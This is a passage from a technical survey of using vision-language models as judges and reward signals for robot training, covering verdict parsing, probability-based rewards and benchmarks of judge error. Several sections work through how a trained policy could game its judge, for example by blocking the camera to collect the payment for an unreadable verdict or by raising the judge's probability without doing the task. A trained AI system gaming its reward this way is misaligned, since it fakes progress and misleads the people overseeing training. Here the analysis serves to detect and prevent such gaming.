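Aamir and Bin Adil measured a related error by comparing their judge with a program that checked only whether a reply contained the right answer. In their example, the right answer is Mars, and the reply "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" abandons it, but the program counts the reply as correct because it contains "Mars". The program underestimated how often the models gave in by about 18 percentage points for one model and 24 for the other.

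Some answers contain both labels. Pires and colleagues told their judges to reply only "good" or "bad", but Llama 2 13B often added a long explanation. In one case it called a man named Wei "bad" for refusing to help, then said he lacked qualities important for "a good person". The table shows which label each of three rules would extract from this answer and from two invented ones. The correct label is "bad" for all three answers.

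| Answer | First label wins | Last label wins | Reject if both appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "This is not a good move." | Good | Good | Good |
| "Bad", then an explanation that mentions "a good person" | Bad | Good | Invalid |
| "It looked like a good move at first, but it was a bad move." | Good | Bad | Invalid |

If the prompt asks for the verdict first, the parser should take the first label and ignore the explanation, but if it asks for the explanation first, the last label is the better choice. NVIDIA's example asks for an analysis followed by a verdict but takes the first label, so it relies on the judge not writing a bracketed label in the analysis. The risk is greater with reasoning models if their intermediate reasoning reaches the parser. NVIDIA lists this as a cause of occasional parse failures and recommends removing the reasoning before parsing.

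### Answers that stop before the verdict

If a model gives its verdict at the end of its response, it may reach the length limit before giving one. In a pilot study, Ayyagari asked two models to compare chatbot answers and parsed their verdicts from free text. Parsing failed for about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and almost none of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

Ayyagari had set Gemini's reasoning budget to 128 tokens, the lowest the model accepts, and capped the output at 4,096. Explanations for this kind of comparison normally take a few hundred tokens. He attributes the overlong ones to the model repeating itself until it hit the cap, and thinks a normal reasoning budget would probably prevent this. The 24% therefore shows the risk of such settings and is a poor estimate of how Gemini usually performs.

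Constrained decoding cut the failures to about zero, though the exact reason is unclear. A model looping inside the explanation field would still hit the cap before it reached the verdict, so Ayyagari infers that the constraint made loops rarer.

Asking for the verdict first avoids the problem, but the model then can't use written reasoning to reach it. Laddha and colleagues compared ten-token verdicts with reasoned ones for 13 judges. The quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 judges on maths, while the reasoned ones were more accurate for 8 on general tasks. On a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised one judge's accuracy from 71% to 95%. The team could not test the ten-token limit on models that always reason, because their reasoning used up the ten tokens before any verdict appeared.

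An engineer can't assume that the parse failure rate will stay the same when the prompt changes. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support*, one large Qwen3 model had almost no parse failures in most settings but had many when it had to reason step by step in Greek.

### Refusals and missing verdicts

A judge model's reply may also contain no verdict. In work by Pires and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that it could not call someone good or bad on such limited information, and Phi-4 often replied with a list of ethical considerations. A model might respond this way when asked whether a robot treated a person considerately, though it is unlikely to when asked about a drawer.

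*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that rewords the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, records refusals separately from malformed answers. It keeps the raw text of a malformed answer and never assigns it the nearest label. Refusals are worth recording separately because such rewording can change whether a judge answers. Discarding them can also make comparisons between judges unfair, since a judge that refuses the hard cases is then scored only on the easier ones.

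An engineer could ask a second language model to extract the verdict from an answer that a parser can't read. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) tests this approach. Many models had judged whether pieces of code had a security flaw, and three other models read their answers. When an answer contained a verdict line, the readers nearly always agreed with it, with median agreement between 96.8% and 99.9%. About 5,200 answers had no such line. Depending on the reader, the second model labelled 44% to 57% of those "vulnerable" and 43% to 55% "not vulnerable". The readers were thus most consistent on answers that a simple parser could have handled, while the results for the other answers depended on which reader was used.

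### Numbers on the wrong scale

A judge asked for a score may write it as a word, pick a number outside the allowed range or give a range such as "7 to 8". A parser can reject all of these. Wrong numbers that look valid are more dangerous because the parser accepts them.

Laddha and colleagues also used a cascade for scores from 1 to 5. If it finds no clearly marked score, it takes the last whole number from 1 to 5 in the text. Suppose the drawer judge ignores the scale and writes, "The gripper caught the handle after 3 tries. I would rate this 8/10." The cascade would skip the 8 and the 10, which are out of range, and return 3, the number of tries.

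Percentages can go wrong in a similar way. If the prompt asks for a number from 0 to 100 and the judge writes 0.5 to mean half open, a range check accepts it, and dividing by 100 gives a reward of 0.005 instead of 0.5. A list of percentages, like the one in *D&A*, also needs a length check. If the judge skips the fourth frame, every later percentage goes to the frame before the one it describes, so a slip in frame 10 lowers the reward for frame 9.

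### What an unreadable answer pays

When the parser can't extract a verdict, the system still has to handle the attempt. Lafite-RL gives a reward of 0, halfway between its +1 and −1. NVIDIA's example gives 1 for "complied", 0 for "refused", and 0.5 if the parser finds neither label or the call to the judge fails. Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2 again in the same conversation and dropped the pair if the second answer was also unreadable. Kwon and colleagues left attempts with unreadable verdicts out of the training. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used the strictest rule, counting a reply as a failure if the judge labels it "unknown", though this was for testing chatbots rather than training them.

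A middle value looks neutral, but it can reward the policy for confusing the judge. Suppose the drawer policy succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and the judge is always right when it can see the drawer. A success pays 1, a failure pays 0 and an unclear attempt pays 0.5. A policy that tries to open the drawer in full view of the camera earns on average

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

A policy that always parks the arm in front of the camera earns 0.5 without opening anything. It does not have to hide every attempt to profit, either. If it hides a share u of them, its average reward is

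0.5u + 0.2(1 − u) = 0.2 + 0.3u

The average reward rises steadily with u. Hiding one attempt in six adds 0.05 to the average, as much as raising the success rate from 20% to 25% with every attempt in full view. Hiding is probably also easier to learn. Trying yields a higher average reward than hiding only when the policy succeeds more than half the time, and a policy that has learned to hide may never reach that success rate.

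The zero that Lafite-RL gives an unreadable verdict has the same break-even point. If 20% of the arm's moves are good, readable verdicts average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so an unreadable one earns more. The 100 points that Lafite-RL's simulator gives for reaching the goal are a safeguard, which a system trained only on verdicts lacks. The danger that a policy learns to prompt unreadable verdicts is inferred from this arithmetic rather than observed, and it is real only if the policy's behaviour can affect whether the answer is readable.

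When the judge gives no usable verdict, the reward should depend on the cause. A server outage has nothing to do with what the robot did, so the system can query the judge again and drop the attempt if that fails too. If the judge answers that it cannot tell whether the drawer is open, the robot may have caused the problem, and giving the same reward as for a failed attempt removes the incentive to hide the result. The prompt should offer "unclear" as a label so that the parser can distinguish an uncertain answer from a badly formatted one.

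A repeated query should ask only for the missing label. Aamir and Bin Adil found that their two small models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases after objections such as "Are you sure?" A larger judge may change its answer less often, but there is no reason to risk this when the query could be "Reply with yes, no or unclear."

### When failures are harder to read than successes

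Parse failures do the least harm when they are equally common for good and bad behaviour. Let s be the share of successes with an unreadable verdict, f the share of failures with one, and d the payment for an unreadable verdict. If the judge is otherwise correct, a success earns 1 − (1 − d)s on average and a failure earns df. The difference between them is what drives learning:

difference = 1 − (1 − d)s − df

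If successes and failures each lose 24% of their verdicts (s = f = 0.24), the difference is 0.76 whatever the value of d, so the policy gets a weaker signal.

In practice, parse failures can be more common in some kinds of cases than in others. Pires and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 declined to answer more often when the person in the story had not helped. A negative verdict can also become unreadable when the model explains it, as Llama 2 did with "bad", because an explanation of what is wrong may mention what would have been good. A model judging a robot might similarly write more about failed attempts than successful ones, and so reach its length limit more often on the failures. But Ayyagari looked for a pattern in Gemini's 24% and did not find the failures concentrated in any identifiable group of prompts.

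Suppose the drawer policy makes 100 attempts and 20 succeed. The parser cannot read the verdict for 1 of the successes and 32 of the failures. The true success rate is 0.20, but the average reward depends on the rule for unreadable verdicts.

| Rule for unreadable verdicts | Calculation | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay 0 | 19 / 100 | 0.19 |
| Drop the attempt | 19 / 67 | 0.28 |
| Pay 0.5 | (19 + 16.5) / 100 | 0.355 |

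Dropping attempts makes the policy look better than it is, because most of the missing attempts are failures. Training also never discourages those 32 failures. Under the 0.5 rule, training favours them over failures that the judge can read, so the policy can raise its reward by replacing a readable failure with an unreadable one, without opening any more drawers.

A reward of 0 comes closest here only because nearly all the successes were readable. If the arm tended to block the camera after opening the drawer, this rule would give real successes no reward. The policy might then learn to move the arm aside, which could be welcome, or it might struggle to learn the task at all.

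### Testing the parser

Four checks would catch most of these errors, and the first two take little time.

1. Write edge cases by hand, with the number that each should produce. For the drawer, they should include "unsuccessful", "not a good move", "Yes, the knob turned", an answer with both labels, an empty answer, an answer that stops mid-sentence, a refusal, "8/10" on a five-point scale and a JSON object with an empty verdict. Run them again after every change to the prompt, the judge or the parser.

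2. Count each label on attempts with known outcomes. If half of the recorded attempts failed and the parser reports no failures, something is broken, as it was when Aamir and Bin Adil counted 190 to 0. A single repeated value is equally suspicious. NVIDIA's troubleshooting table gives mismatched labels as the likely cause of a reward that is always 0. In its own example code, labels that never match would produce a constant 0.5.

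3. Log the parse-failure rate and set a threshold that stops the run. Ayyagari's program stopped if more than 1% of the verdicts in a run were unreadable, or more than 0.5% after the first re-run. Robot training may need a lower limit when successes are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed and 10 of the failures are unreadable. At 0.5 each, these 10 failures earn 5 points while the successes earn 20, so a failure rate of 1% supplies a fifth of the total reward. The log should also show the rate separately for successes and failures wherever the true outcome is known, and over time. A rate that climbs during training may mean that the policy has found a way to confuse the judge.

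4. Read the unparsed answers, along with a random sample of the parsed ones. Aamir and Bin Adil read all 11 retracted and unclear verdicts in their pilot and found one that the judge had labelled too cautiously. The parsed sample matters because substring and negation errors never appear among the failures.

All four checks are easier if the system saves the judge's full text with each number. Aamir and Bin Adil had stored their transcripts, so they could correct every labelling error by regrading, which took minutes. A robot policy already trained on the wrong numbers has to be retrained, so the checks should come before the first update.

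## Reading the answer's probability instead of its text

Before a language model writes a word, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software then picks a token, often the most probable one. Suppose the drawer judge's probability for "yes" is 0.55 after one attempt and 0.99 after another. The judge may write "yes" both times, and a parser would then give both attempts a reward of 1. A program that reads the probability can distinguish the two attempts, and it needs no parser because the model doesn't have to write anything.

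### How TOPReward scores a video

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, used this probability to estimate how far a robot has got with a task. Their prompt starts with the video. It then states that the video shows a robot completing the task, names the task, and tells the model to "decide whether the above statement is True or not". The last words are "The answer is:", and the program reads the probability that the next token is "True". The reward for the video up to time t is the natural logarithm of that probability:

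rₜ = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction)

The log-probability reward is 0 when the probability is 1 and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A probability of 0.5 gives −0.69, and 0.01 gives −4.61. Because the change in reward depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.30, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.99 adds only 0.68. This may help a policy that is far from success, but a policy can also gain more reward by making a hopeless attempt look slightly less hopeless than by finishing a nearly complete one.

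Chen and colleagues chose "True" because its average probability differed more between successful and failed attempts than that of any other token. They also tried scoring the probability of the whole instruction given the video, which worked less well. They guess that a model assigns a high probability to an instruction whenever the objects it names are in view, so a video showing an apple makes "peel the apple" likely even if the robot never peels it.

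To trace progress, they score a series of clips that all begin at the first frame and end at later and later points. For evaluation, they then rescale the rewards within each attempt:

s = (r − lowest r) / (highest r − lowest r)

This rescaling can only be done after the attempt ends, and it hides failure. If the drawer opens and the rewards are −6, −3 and −0.2, the rescaled values are 0, 0.52 and 1. If the drawer stays shut and the rewards are −6, −5.8 and −5.5, the rescaled values are 0, 0.4 and 1, so the failed attempt also ends at full progress. Chen and colleagues use the rescaled values only to study progress within an attempt. An engineer who wants rewards during the attempt needs the raw values.

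### Probabilities against written percentages

The main comparison is with GVL, a method from Ma and colleagues that shuffles the frames and prompts the model to write a completion percentage for each. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's scores and the frames' true order. Chen and colleagues tested on 497 successful attempts from ManiRewardBench, a set of real robot tasks they collected, and on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot recordings.

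| Data | Model | Written percentages | Probability of "True" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ManiRewardBench | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.316 | 0.942 |
| ManiRewardBench | Molmo2-8B | −0.003 | 0.619 |
| Open X-Embodiment | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.218 | 0.874 |
| Open X-Embodiment | Molmo2-8B | −0.019 | 0.525 |
| Open X-Embodiment | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.572 | 0.430 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that small open models follow the video better than one would think from the numbers they write, and that their difficulty is in producing those numbers. The rise from 0.316 to 0.942 is large for an unchanged model. But the two methods also present the frames differently: GVL shuffles them, while TOPReward shows them in order. Some of the gain could therefore come from the order of the frames, or from the clips getting longer, rather than from reading probabilities.

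Gemini-2.5-Pro is the exception. Its written percentages did better than its answer probabilities on all four groups of robots in ManiRewardBench, as well as on Open X-Embodiment. Chen and colleagues say this may be partly due to the chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Google's interface always adds a template, whereas they gave the open models the prompt without one. When they added one, the average correlation on three of the robot groups fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. They tested this effect only on the open models.

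### Rising with time and following the instruction

A model whose output simply rose with time would get a perfect score on this measure, whatever the instruction, and a test on 497 successful attempts could not detect the problem. Ma and colleagues had already seen a model behave much like this when it received the frames in their normal order, which is how TOPReward supplies them.

Chen and colleagues therefore separately tested whether the reward depends on the instruction. They scored videos of 20 tasks against all 20 instructions, converted the scores to positive weights, and rescaled the grid until every row and column added up to 1. If the reward ignored the instruction, the correct pairs of video and instruction would have an average weight of 1/20, or 0.05. The correct pairs averaged 0.420 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.149 with Robometer, which was trained on robot data.

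They also compared raw rewards on 150 successful attempts. The average was −1.68 with the correct instruction and −5.04 with one from another task. The difference of 3.36 means that the correct instruction made "True" about 29 times as probable, in the geometric average, so the reward doesn't depend only on how much time has passed. However, −1.68 corresponds to a probability of only 0.19, so a success threshold of 0.5 would probably reject many of these attempts.

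The grid test is also easier than providing a live reward. Rescaling the rows and columns can correct for a video or instruction that is consistently scored too high, but a robot in training gets the raw score. An instruction borrowed from another task will also often differ from the correct one by more than "middle" differs from "upper".

*D&A* describes a task that required a finer distinction. The robot had to put the fruit, a banana, in a bowl, but the starting policy kept grasping an ice cream cone and succeeded only 10% of the time. With TOPReward as the live reward, attempts with the cone scored high as well as attempts with the banana, so the reward didn't reliably separate the wrong object from the right one, and the success rate after training was 5%. With the reward that *D&A* proposes, it reached 100% in about 90 minutes. This is a single task, and the researchers were testing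 a rival to their own method.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, also got much lower figures for TOPReward with a Qwen3-VL model of the same size. On their recordings, its correlation with time was 0.40 to 0.42. Its final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task with a score of 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. They too were comparing it with their own model. They used different recordings and a different correlation, a linear one. The choice of correlation can't explain the gap, because Chen and colleagues report a linear correlation of 0.915 on ManiRewardBench. The prompt might explain it, given how a chat template affected the same kind of model.

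Chen and colleagues report much better results for judging whether an attempt succeeded. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, Qwen3-VL-8B reached an AUROC of 0.939. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so chance is 0.50. The score in this test was the sum of two quantities, not the plain reward. The first was how much the gap between log p("True") and log p("False") grew over the attempt, and the second was the gap between log p("Yes") and log p("No") for the whole video. They standardised both quantities over all the attempts in the test, which a robot that has just finished one attempt can't do.

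Chen and colleagues used TOPReward to help train policies from recordings. For each of six tasks, they collected 50 demonstrations and trained a policy to imitate them, giving more weight to steps that raised the reward. A rise of 1 in the log-probability multiplied a step's weight by 1.22, a fall of 1 multiplied it by 0.82, and no weight could exceed 2. Over ten trials per task, with credit for partial success, the weighted policies scored a total of 40.67 out of 60, compared with 28.67 for policies trained on the same demonstrations without weights. Scores improved on all six tasks. The policies only imitated recordings, so they could not discover new behaviour that the judge overrates.

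### Comparing "true" with "false"

TOPReward's formula uses the probability of only one token, so the reward also depends on how much probability goes to irrelevant words. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.4, "False" has 0.1, and other words share the remaining 0.5. If a small change to the prompt halves the probabilities of "True" and "False", the reward drops by 0.69, although "True" is still four times as likely as "False".

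*RoboJev* avoids this by comparing the two answers only with each other. If z₁ is the logit of "true" and z₀ the logit of "false", the probability of success is

p = exp((z₁ + b₁)/T) / [exp((z₀ + b₀)/T) + exp((z₁ + b₁)/T)]

The constants b₀ and b₁ can correct a bias towards one answer. In the released model they are only about +0.0001 and −0.0001. The temperature T controls how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. If z₁ is 3 and z₀ is 1, the gap is 2. With the released temperature of 0.9, p = 1/(1 + exp(−2/0.9)) = 0.90. At a temperature of 1, p would be 0.88.

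T is used to calibrate the judge. A judge is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the attempts to which it gives a probability of 0.8 succeed. *RoboJev*'s developer tried temperatures from 0.25 to 5.20 and kept the one that best fitted the outcomes of attempts set aside for this purpose. With both constants near zero, changing T does not affect which of two attempts scores higher or which side of 0.5 an attempt falls on. The choice of T matters when the probability itself is the reward or when the cut-off is not 0.5.

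The developer further trained a general model, JEV-27B-VL, on 52,598 recorded attempts. Some of these came from the same SO-101 robot arm and setting as the first test below. The second test uses laboratories and robot set-ups absent from that training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures.

| Measure | SO-101 (268 attempts) | Unfamiliar laboratories (459 attempts) |
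| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy, *RoboJev* | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| Balanced accuracy, starting model | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| AUROC, *RoboJev* | 0.993 | 0.890 |
| AUROC, starting model | 0.979 | 0.900 |
| Calibration error, *RoboJev* | 0.032 | 0.148 |

The extra training helped on the familiar robot but brought no detectable gain elsewhere. To calculate the calibration error, the developer sorts attempts into ten groups by predicted probability, then averages the gaps between each group's average prediction and its actual success rate. In the unfamiliar laboratories, the predictions were off by about 15 percentage points on average and were often too low. Using them as rewards there would give many successful attempts too little reward.

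The same tests included leading commercial models that wrote their probability as a number. GPT-6 Astra, which had supplied some of *RoboJev*'s training labels, scored 93.3% on the SO-101 attempts and 77.8% in the unfamiliar laboratories. It was given four frames per attempt, while *RoboJev* had at least ten. So a strong model can write a usable probability, which fits the exception Chen and colleagues found with Gemini. Reading token probabilities seems to help most with small open models. It is also cheap, since *RoboJev* takes about a quarter of a second per attempt on one H100 processor, or roughly $0.19 for 1,000 verdicts.

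### A cut-off of 0.8

Some systems turn the probability back into a yes or no, but with a stricter cut-off than the one implied by the model's text answer. *VLAW* trains a robot policy partly on attempts imagined by a video generator, which predicts what the cameras would show if the robot acted. A judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, picks out the successes for the policy to imitate. The researchers first trained the judge briefly on real attempts with known outcomes.

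The judge's text answers were too often "yes", so the researchers accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. They labelled 40 attempts by hand to compare this rule with using the text answer.

| True outcome | Plain answer: yes | Plain answer: no | Cut-off 0.8: accepted | Cut-off 0.8: rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success (22) | 15 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Failure (18) | 8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

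False positives fell from 8 to 2, while false negatives rose from 7 to 12. The cut-off barely changed the judge's overall accuracy, with 26 correct verdicts instead of 25, but it raised the share of real successes among the accepted attempts from 15 of 23 to 10 of 12. This suits *VLAW* because its generator produces 500 imagined attempts per task. Losing half of the real successes wastes some computing, while each false positive trains the policy on a failure.

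The trade-off would be worse for a policy that rarely succeeds. If only 2 of 100 attempts succeeded, the cut-off would accept about 1 success and 11 failures at the rates in the table. *VLAW* started from a policy that already succeeded 46% of the time. The rates are also rough, since 2 false positives out of 18 failures is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 33%.

A cut-off of 0.8 won't necessarily suit another judge. In the unfamiliar laboratories, *RoboJev*'s probabilities were often too low, which would call for a lower cut-off. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested several models on text tasks, with a separate yes-or-no question for each option. The best cut-off on the probability of "yes" ranged from 0.05 to 0.63, depending on the model and the task. An engineer has to set the cut-off using labelled attempts from the robot and room that will be used for training.

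### Access, calibration and optimisation

The method works only if the model's provider reveals token probabilities. According to *D&A*, they are unavailable for Gemini 3. Without them, an engineer can ask the model the same question many times and count the yeses, but ten queries give only eleven possible scores and cost ten times as much. A stronger model also doesn't guarantee a better reward. On ManiRewardBench, TOPReward's correlation was lower with Qwen3-VL-32B (0.864) than with the 8-billion-parameter version (0.942), though the larger model scored slightly higher on Open X-Embodiment. *D&A* also found that TOPReward got worse as models became more capable.

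Removing the parser also removes its warnings, because the judge can't answer "unclear", just as it can't when a schema permits only "yes" and "no". In one of *RoboJev*'s test sets, a person watched 200 videos from public robot datasets and couldn't tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded. The model still produces a probability for such videos.

Zhang and colleagues describe the scores of models without reward training as a "semantic prior" rather than a calibrated measure of progress. Further training and a well-chosen temperature can improve calibration, but only for the kinds of attempts used to check it, and the policy's attempts change as it learns. Suppose the judge gives each of 100 attempts a 0.6 probability of success, and 60 of them open the middle drawer as instructed while 40 pull the upper one. The judge is perfectly calibrated on these attempts. If the policy then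 learns to pull the upper drawer more often, until only 30 of every 100 such attempts succeed, the judge still gives each one 0.6.

A policy can learn to raise the model's probability as easily as it can learn to get a "yes". Luo and colleagues trained policies on Robometer's success probability and on the probability-weighted average of RoboReward's possible scores. In both cases, successes and wrong-object failures both increased. *RoboJev*'s developer has built the software for using its probability as a reward but has not yet measured what a policy learns from it.

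## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

To measure a judge's errors, a researcher shows it recorded attempts with known outcomes and compares its verdicts with those outcomes. The judge's accuracy depends on the mix of successes and failures. If the drawer stayed shut in 80 of 100 recordings, a judge that always answers "no" is right 80% of the time, but it would never reward a success. Its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the average of its accuracy on failures (1) and on successes (0).

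Balanced accuracy also shows how much of the training signal survives the judge's errors. If "yes" pays 1 and "no" pays 0, successes earn more than failures on average by

difference = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

A perfect judge gives a difference of 1. The difference falls to 0.54 at a balanced accuracy of 0.77 and to 0.20 at 0.60.

### Thirteen judges on attempts from fourteen sources

Most benchmarks of robot failures come from a single collection effort, with the same robots, cameras and way of producing failures. Many of the failures are artificial, such as successful movements that someone has altered, so a judge can score well by recognising traces of the alteration. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) instead combines 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. About three quarters of its failures occurred naturally while a policy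 or a person was controlling the robot. The researchers kept the original collectors' outcome labels, inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand, and replaced any attempts whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

Of the 13 judges tested, six are general-purpose models, two were trained for robot work in general, and five are specialists trained to evaluate robot attempts or detect failures. Each judge received the instruction and the recording, and decided whether the robot had succeeded. The table shows the mean balanced accuracy over 13 of the 14 sources, weighted equally. It omits the remaining source, which contains only failures, because balanced accuracy requires both successes and failures.

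| Judge | Type | Mean balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | General | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | General | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | General | 0.65 |
| Guardian | Specialist | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | Specialist | 0.62 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 |
| ViFailback-8B | Specialist | 0.59 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 |
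| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | General | 0.53 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Specialist | 0.51 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Specialist | 0.50 |

The best judge is therefore wrong about once in four attempts. Its lead over Gemma is too small to matter, and Gemma scores higher (0.76 to 0.74) when all attempts count equally. Stronger general models have appeared since, but GPT-6 Astra's score of 77.8% on *RoboJev*'s recordings from unfamiliar laboratories suggests that such models are still often wrong.

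Simulated attempts were about 1.3 points easier to judge on average than real ones, and the judges' ranking was almost identical on both. An engineer could use simulated attempts for a first selection of judges, though the judges' scores varied less in simulation than on real robots.

### What the judges miss

Scores differ widely between sources, which the averages don't show. Gemma reached 0.95 on a set of deliberate grasping and positioning errors. No judge in the main test exceeded 0.60 on REASSEMBLE, in which a robot arm assembles and disassembles parts on a task board, and the average was 0.52. Success there can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, a difference that may occupy only a few dozen pixels.

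Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that judges do well when they can see which object moved and poorly when the outcome depends on physical contact. They measured the low assembly scores, but their general explanation comes partly from reading a small share of the errors without a fixed procedure. They acknowledge that this reading has no statistical support, and suggest that the judges may also lack knowledge of the board. They also had the impression that judges mostly notice when a robot handles the wrong object. Relying on this impression is risky, because Robometer can overrate pulling the upper drawer in the cabinet example.

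Gemma, the judge examined most closely, tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. In one attempt, a toy ended up at the mouth of a drawer. Gemma's written reasoning left open whether the toy was inside, but its verdict was success. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The apple appears in no later frame, but the reasoning describes it as clearly visible in the bowl. In a third, grapes looked as if they were in the gripper from one camera, while two others showed them on the table. Gemma had all three views and called the attempt a success.

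This lean has not been established for all 13 judges. ViFailback-8B and RoboFAC-7B called nearly everything a failure. Gemini 3 Flash shows some sign of the lean, accepting 18 of the 30 attempts in the source that contains only failures, a set of staged household tasks.

Gemma also wrote more reasoning when it was wrong, averaging 1,868 characters compared with 1,464 when it was right. The errors are therefore unlikely to come from stopping too soon. This doesn't show that reasoning causes errors, because harder attempts may need more of it.

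Cropping the recordings made the judge slightly more accurate. Gemini 3 Flash first received four frames and the instruction, and drew a rectangle around the region that would show the outcome. A program cropped the views from fixed cameras to that rectangle, and Gemini then judged the cropped recording. Mean balanced accuracy rose by about 2.4 points, from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose 10.7 points on one simulated source and fell 4.5 points on a source of bin-picking attempts.

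When Gemma judged and Gemini drew the rectangles, cropping raised the mean from 0.768 to 0.787. Blacking out the surroundings worked almost as well (0.784), but enlarging the cropped picture to full size gave only 0.774. The gain therefore seems to come from removing distractions. On the assembly tasks, cropping brought Gemma to 0.63, which is still far too low for a dependable reward.

### RoboReward's test of five-level scores

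A yes-or-no test cannot measure partial credit. Lee and colleagues built RoboRewardBench to measure how close a judge's score from 1 to 5 comes to the right one. It has 2,831 examples. Of these, 1,000 come from RoboArena, in which laboratories test policies on a shared type of robot and people rate each attempt's progress. The rest come from Open X-Embodiment and include the successful videos that the team cut short or paired with new instructions. It produced those instructions in four steps:

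1. GPT-5 mini describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
2. It plans four instructions that the same video would fulfil to different degrees, from not at all to almost completely.
3. A small text model, Qwen3-4B, writes one instruction for each score from 1 to 4.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions against the video and the scoring rules. If the set is inconsistent, the process starts again.

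In one example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf" and as no progress for "clean the pot on the stove". A score of 1 means no relevant change, 2 means a small but insufficient change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements violated, 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and 5 means complete success.

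A person reviewed every example considered for the test and discarded those whose score did not fit the video. The reviewer could see the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, which may have made some errors harder to notice.

The measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the right one:

MAE = (1/N) Σ |judge's score − correct score|

The table shows nine of the 22 models. The overall figure averages the errors across the data sets.

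| Judge | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.917 | 1.058 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |

RoboReward 8B and 4B are the Qwen3-VL models of the same sizes, trained further on 45,072 examples from the same sources. The test's task descriptions did not appear in that training. After this training, the 8B model's error fell by 0.227 overall, but by only 0.079 on RoboArena, whose attempts and ratings came from real evaluations. Its error ranged from 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks to 1.394 on a set in which two arms handle a towel.

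GPT-5 mini's second place deserves some caution because the model helped write and check many of the examples. On RoboArena, where people supplied the scores, it did slightly worse than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B.

The average error also does not show whether the scores were too high or too low. When Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the closed drawer a 5, its error was 4 levels if the right score was 1. When it gave the open drawer a 2, the error was 3 levels. These errors are similar in size, but the first rewards a failure and the second penalises a success. In a third example, the robot had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. The model gave the video a 5 and described it as ending with the gripper placing the toy on the towel. The video does not clearly show this, and the monkey appears to be still held above the towel at the end.

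### Robometer and Large Reward Models

Robometer, from Liang and colleagues, learned from more than a million attempts by 21 types of robot. It learned to estimate progress in each frame of expert recordings and to predict which of two attempts at the same task was better. The comparisons let the model learn from failed attempts even when nobody has labelled how far each one got, which is often hard to decide.

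Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained three separate judges from Qwen3-VL-8B. One chooses which of two frames is closer to the goal, one estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and one decides whether the task is complete. The researchers used training videos from 24 data sets of robots, human hands and simulations. They labelled the frames by time, so a frame 30% of the way through a demonstration counted as 0.3 progress.

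| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation for the order of frames | 0.257 | 0.296 |
| Average error in progress | 0.378 | 0.302 |
| Progress within 0.2 of the label | 41.95% | 50.58% |
| Progress exactly right | 13.10% | 13.87% |
| Accuracy on whether the task is complete | 69.23% | 69.38% |

The progress judge improved most, but its average error of 0.302 is hard to interpret. A judge that always answered 0.5 would be useless as a reward, yet its average error would be lower, at 0.27, if the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven progress levels, as the training frames were.

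A second test gives better evidence that the progress judge had learned something. Wu and colleagues compared their judges with signals from a simulator on 80 attempts. On attempts by the starting policy, the progress judge had an AUROC of 0.874 and the completion judge 0.660. On attempts by policies trained further, the AUROCs rose to 0.950 and 0.795, although the judges had not changed. An error rate measured on one policy's attempts may therefore not hold for another's.

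### Why robot-specific training helps in some tests and not in others

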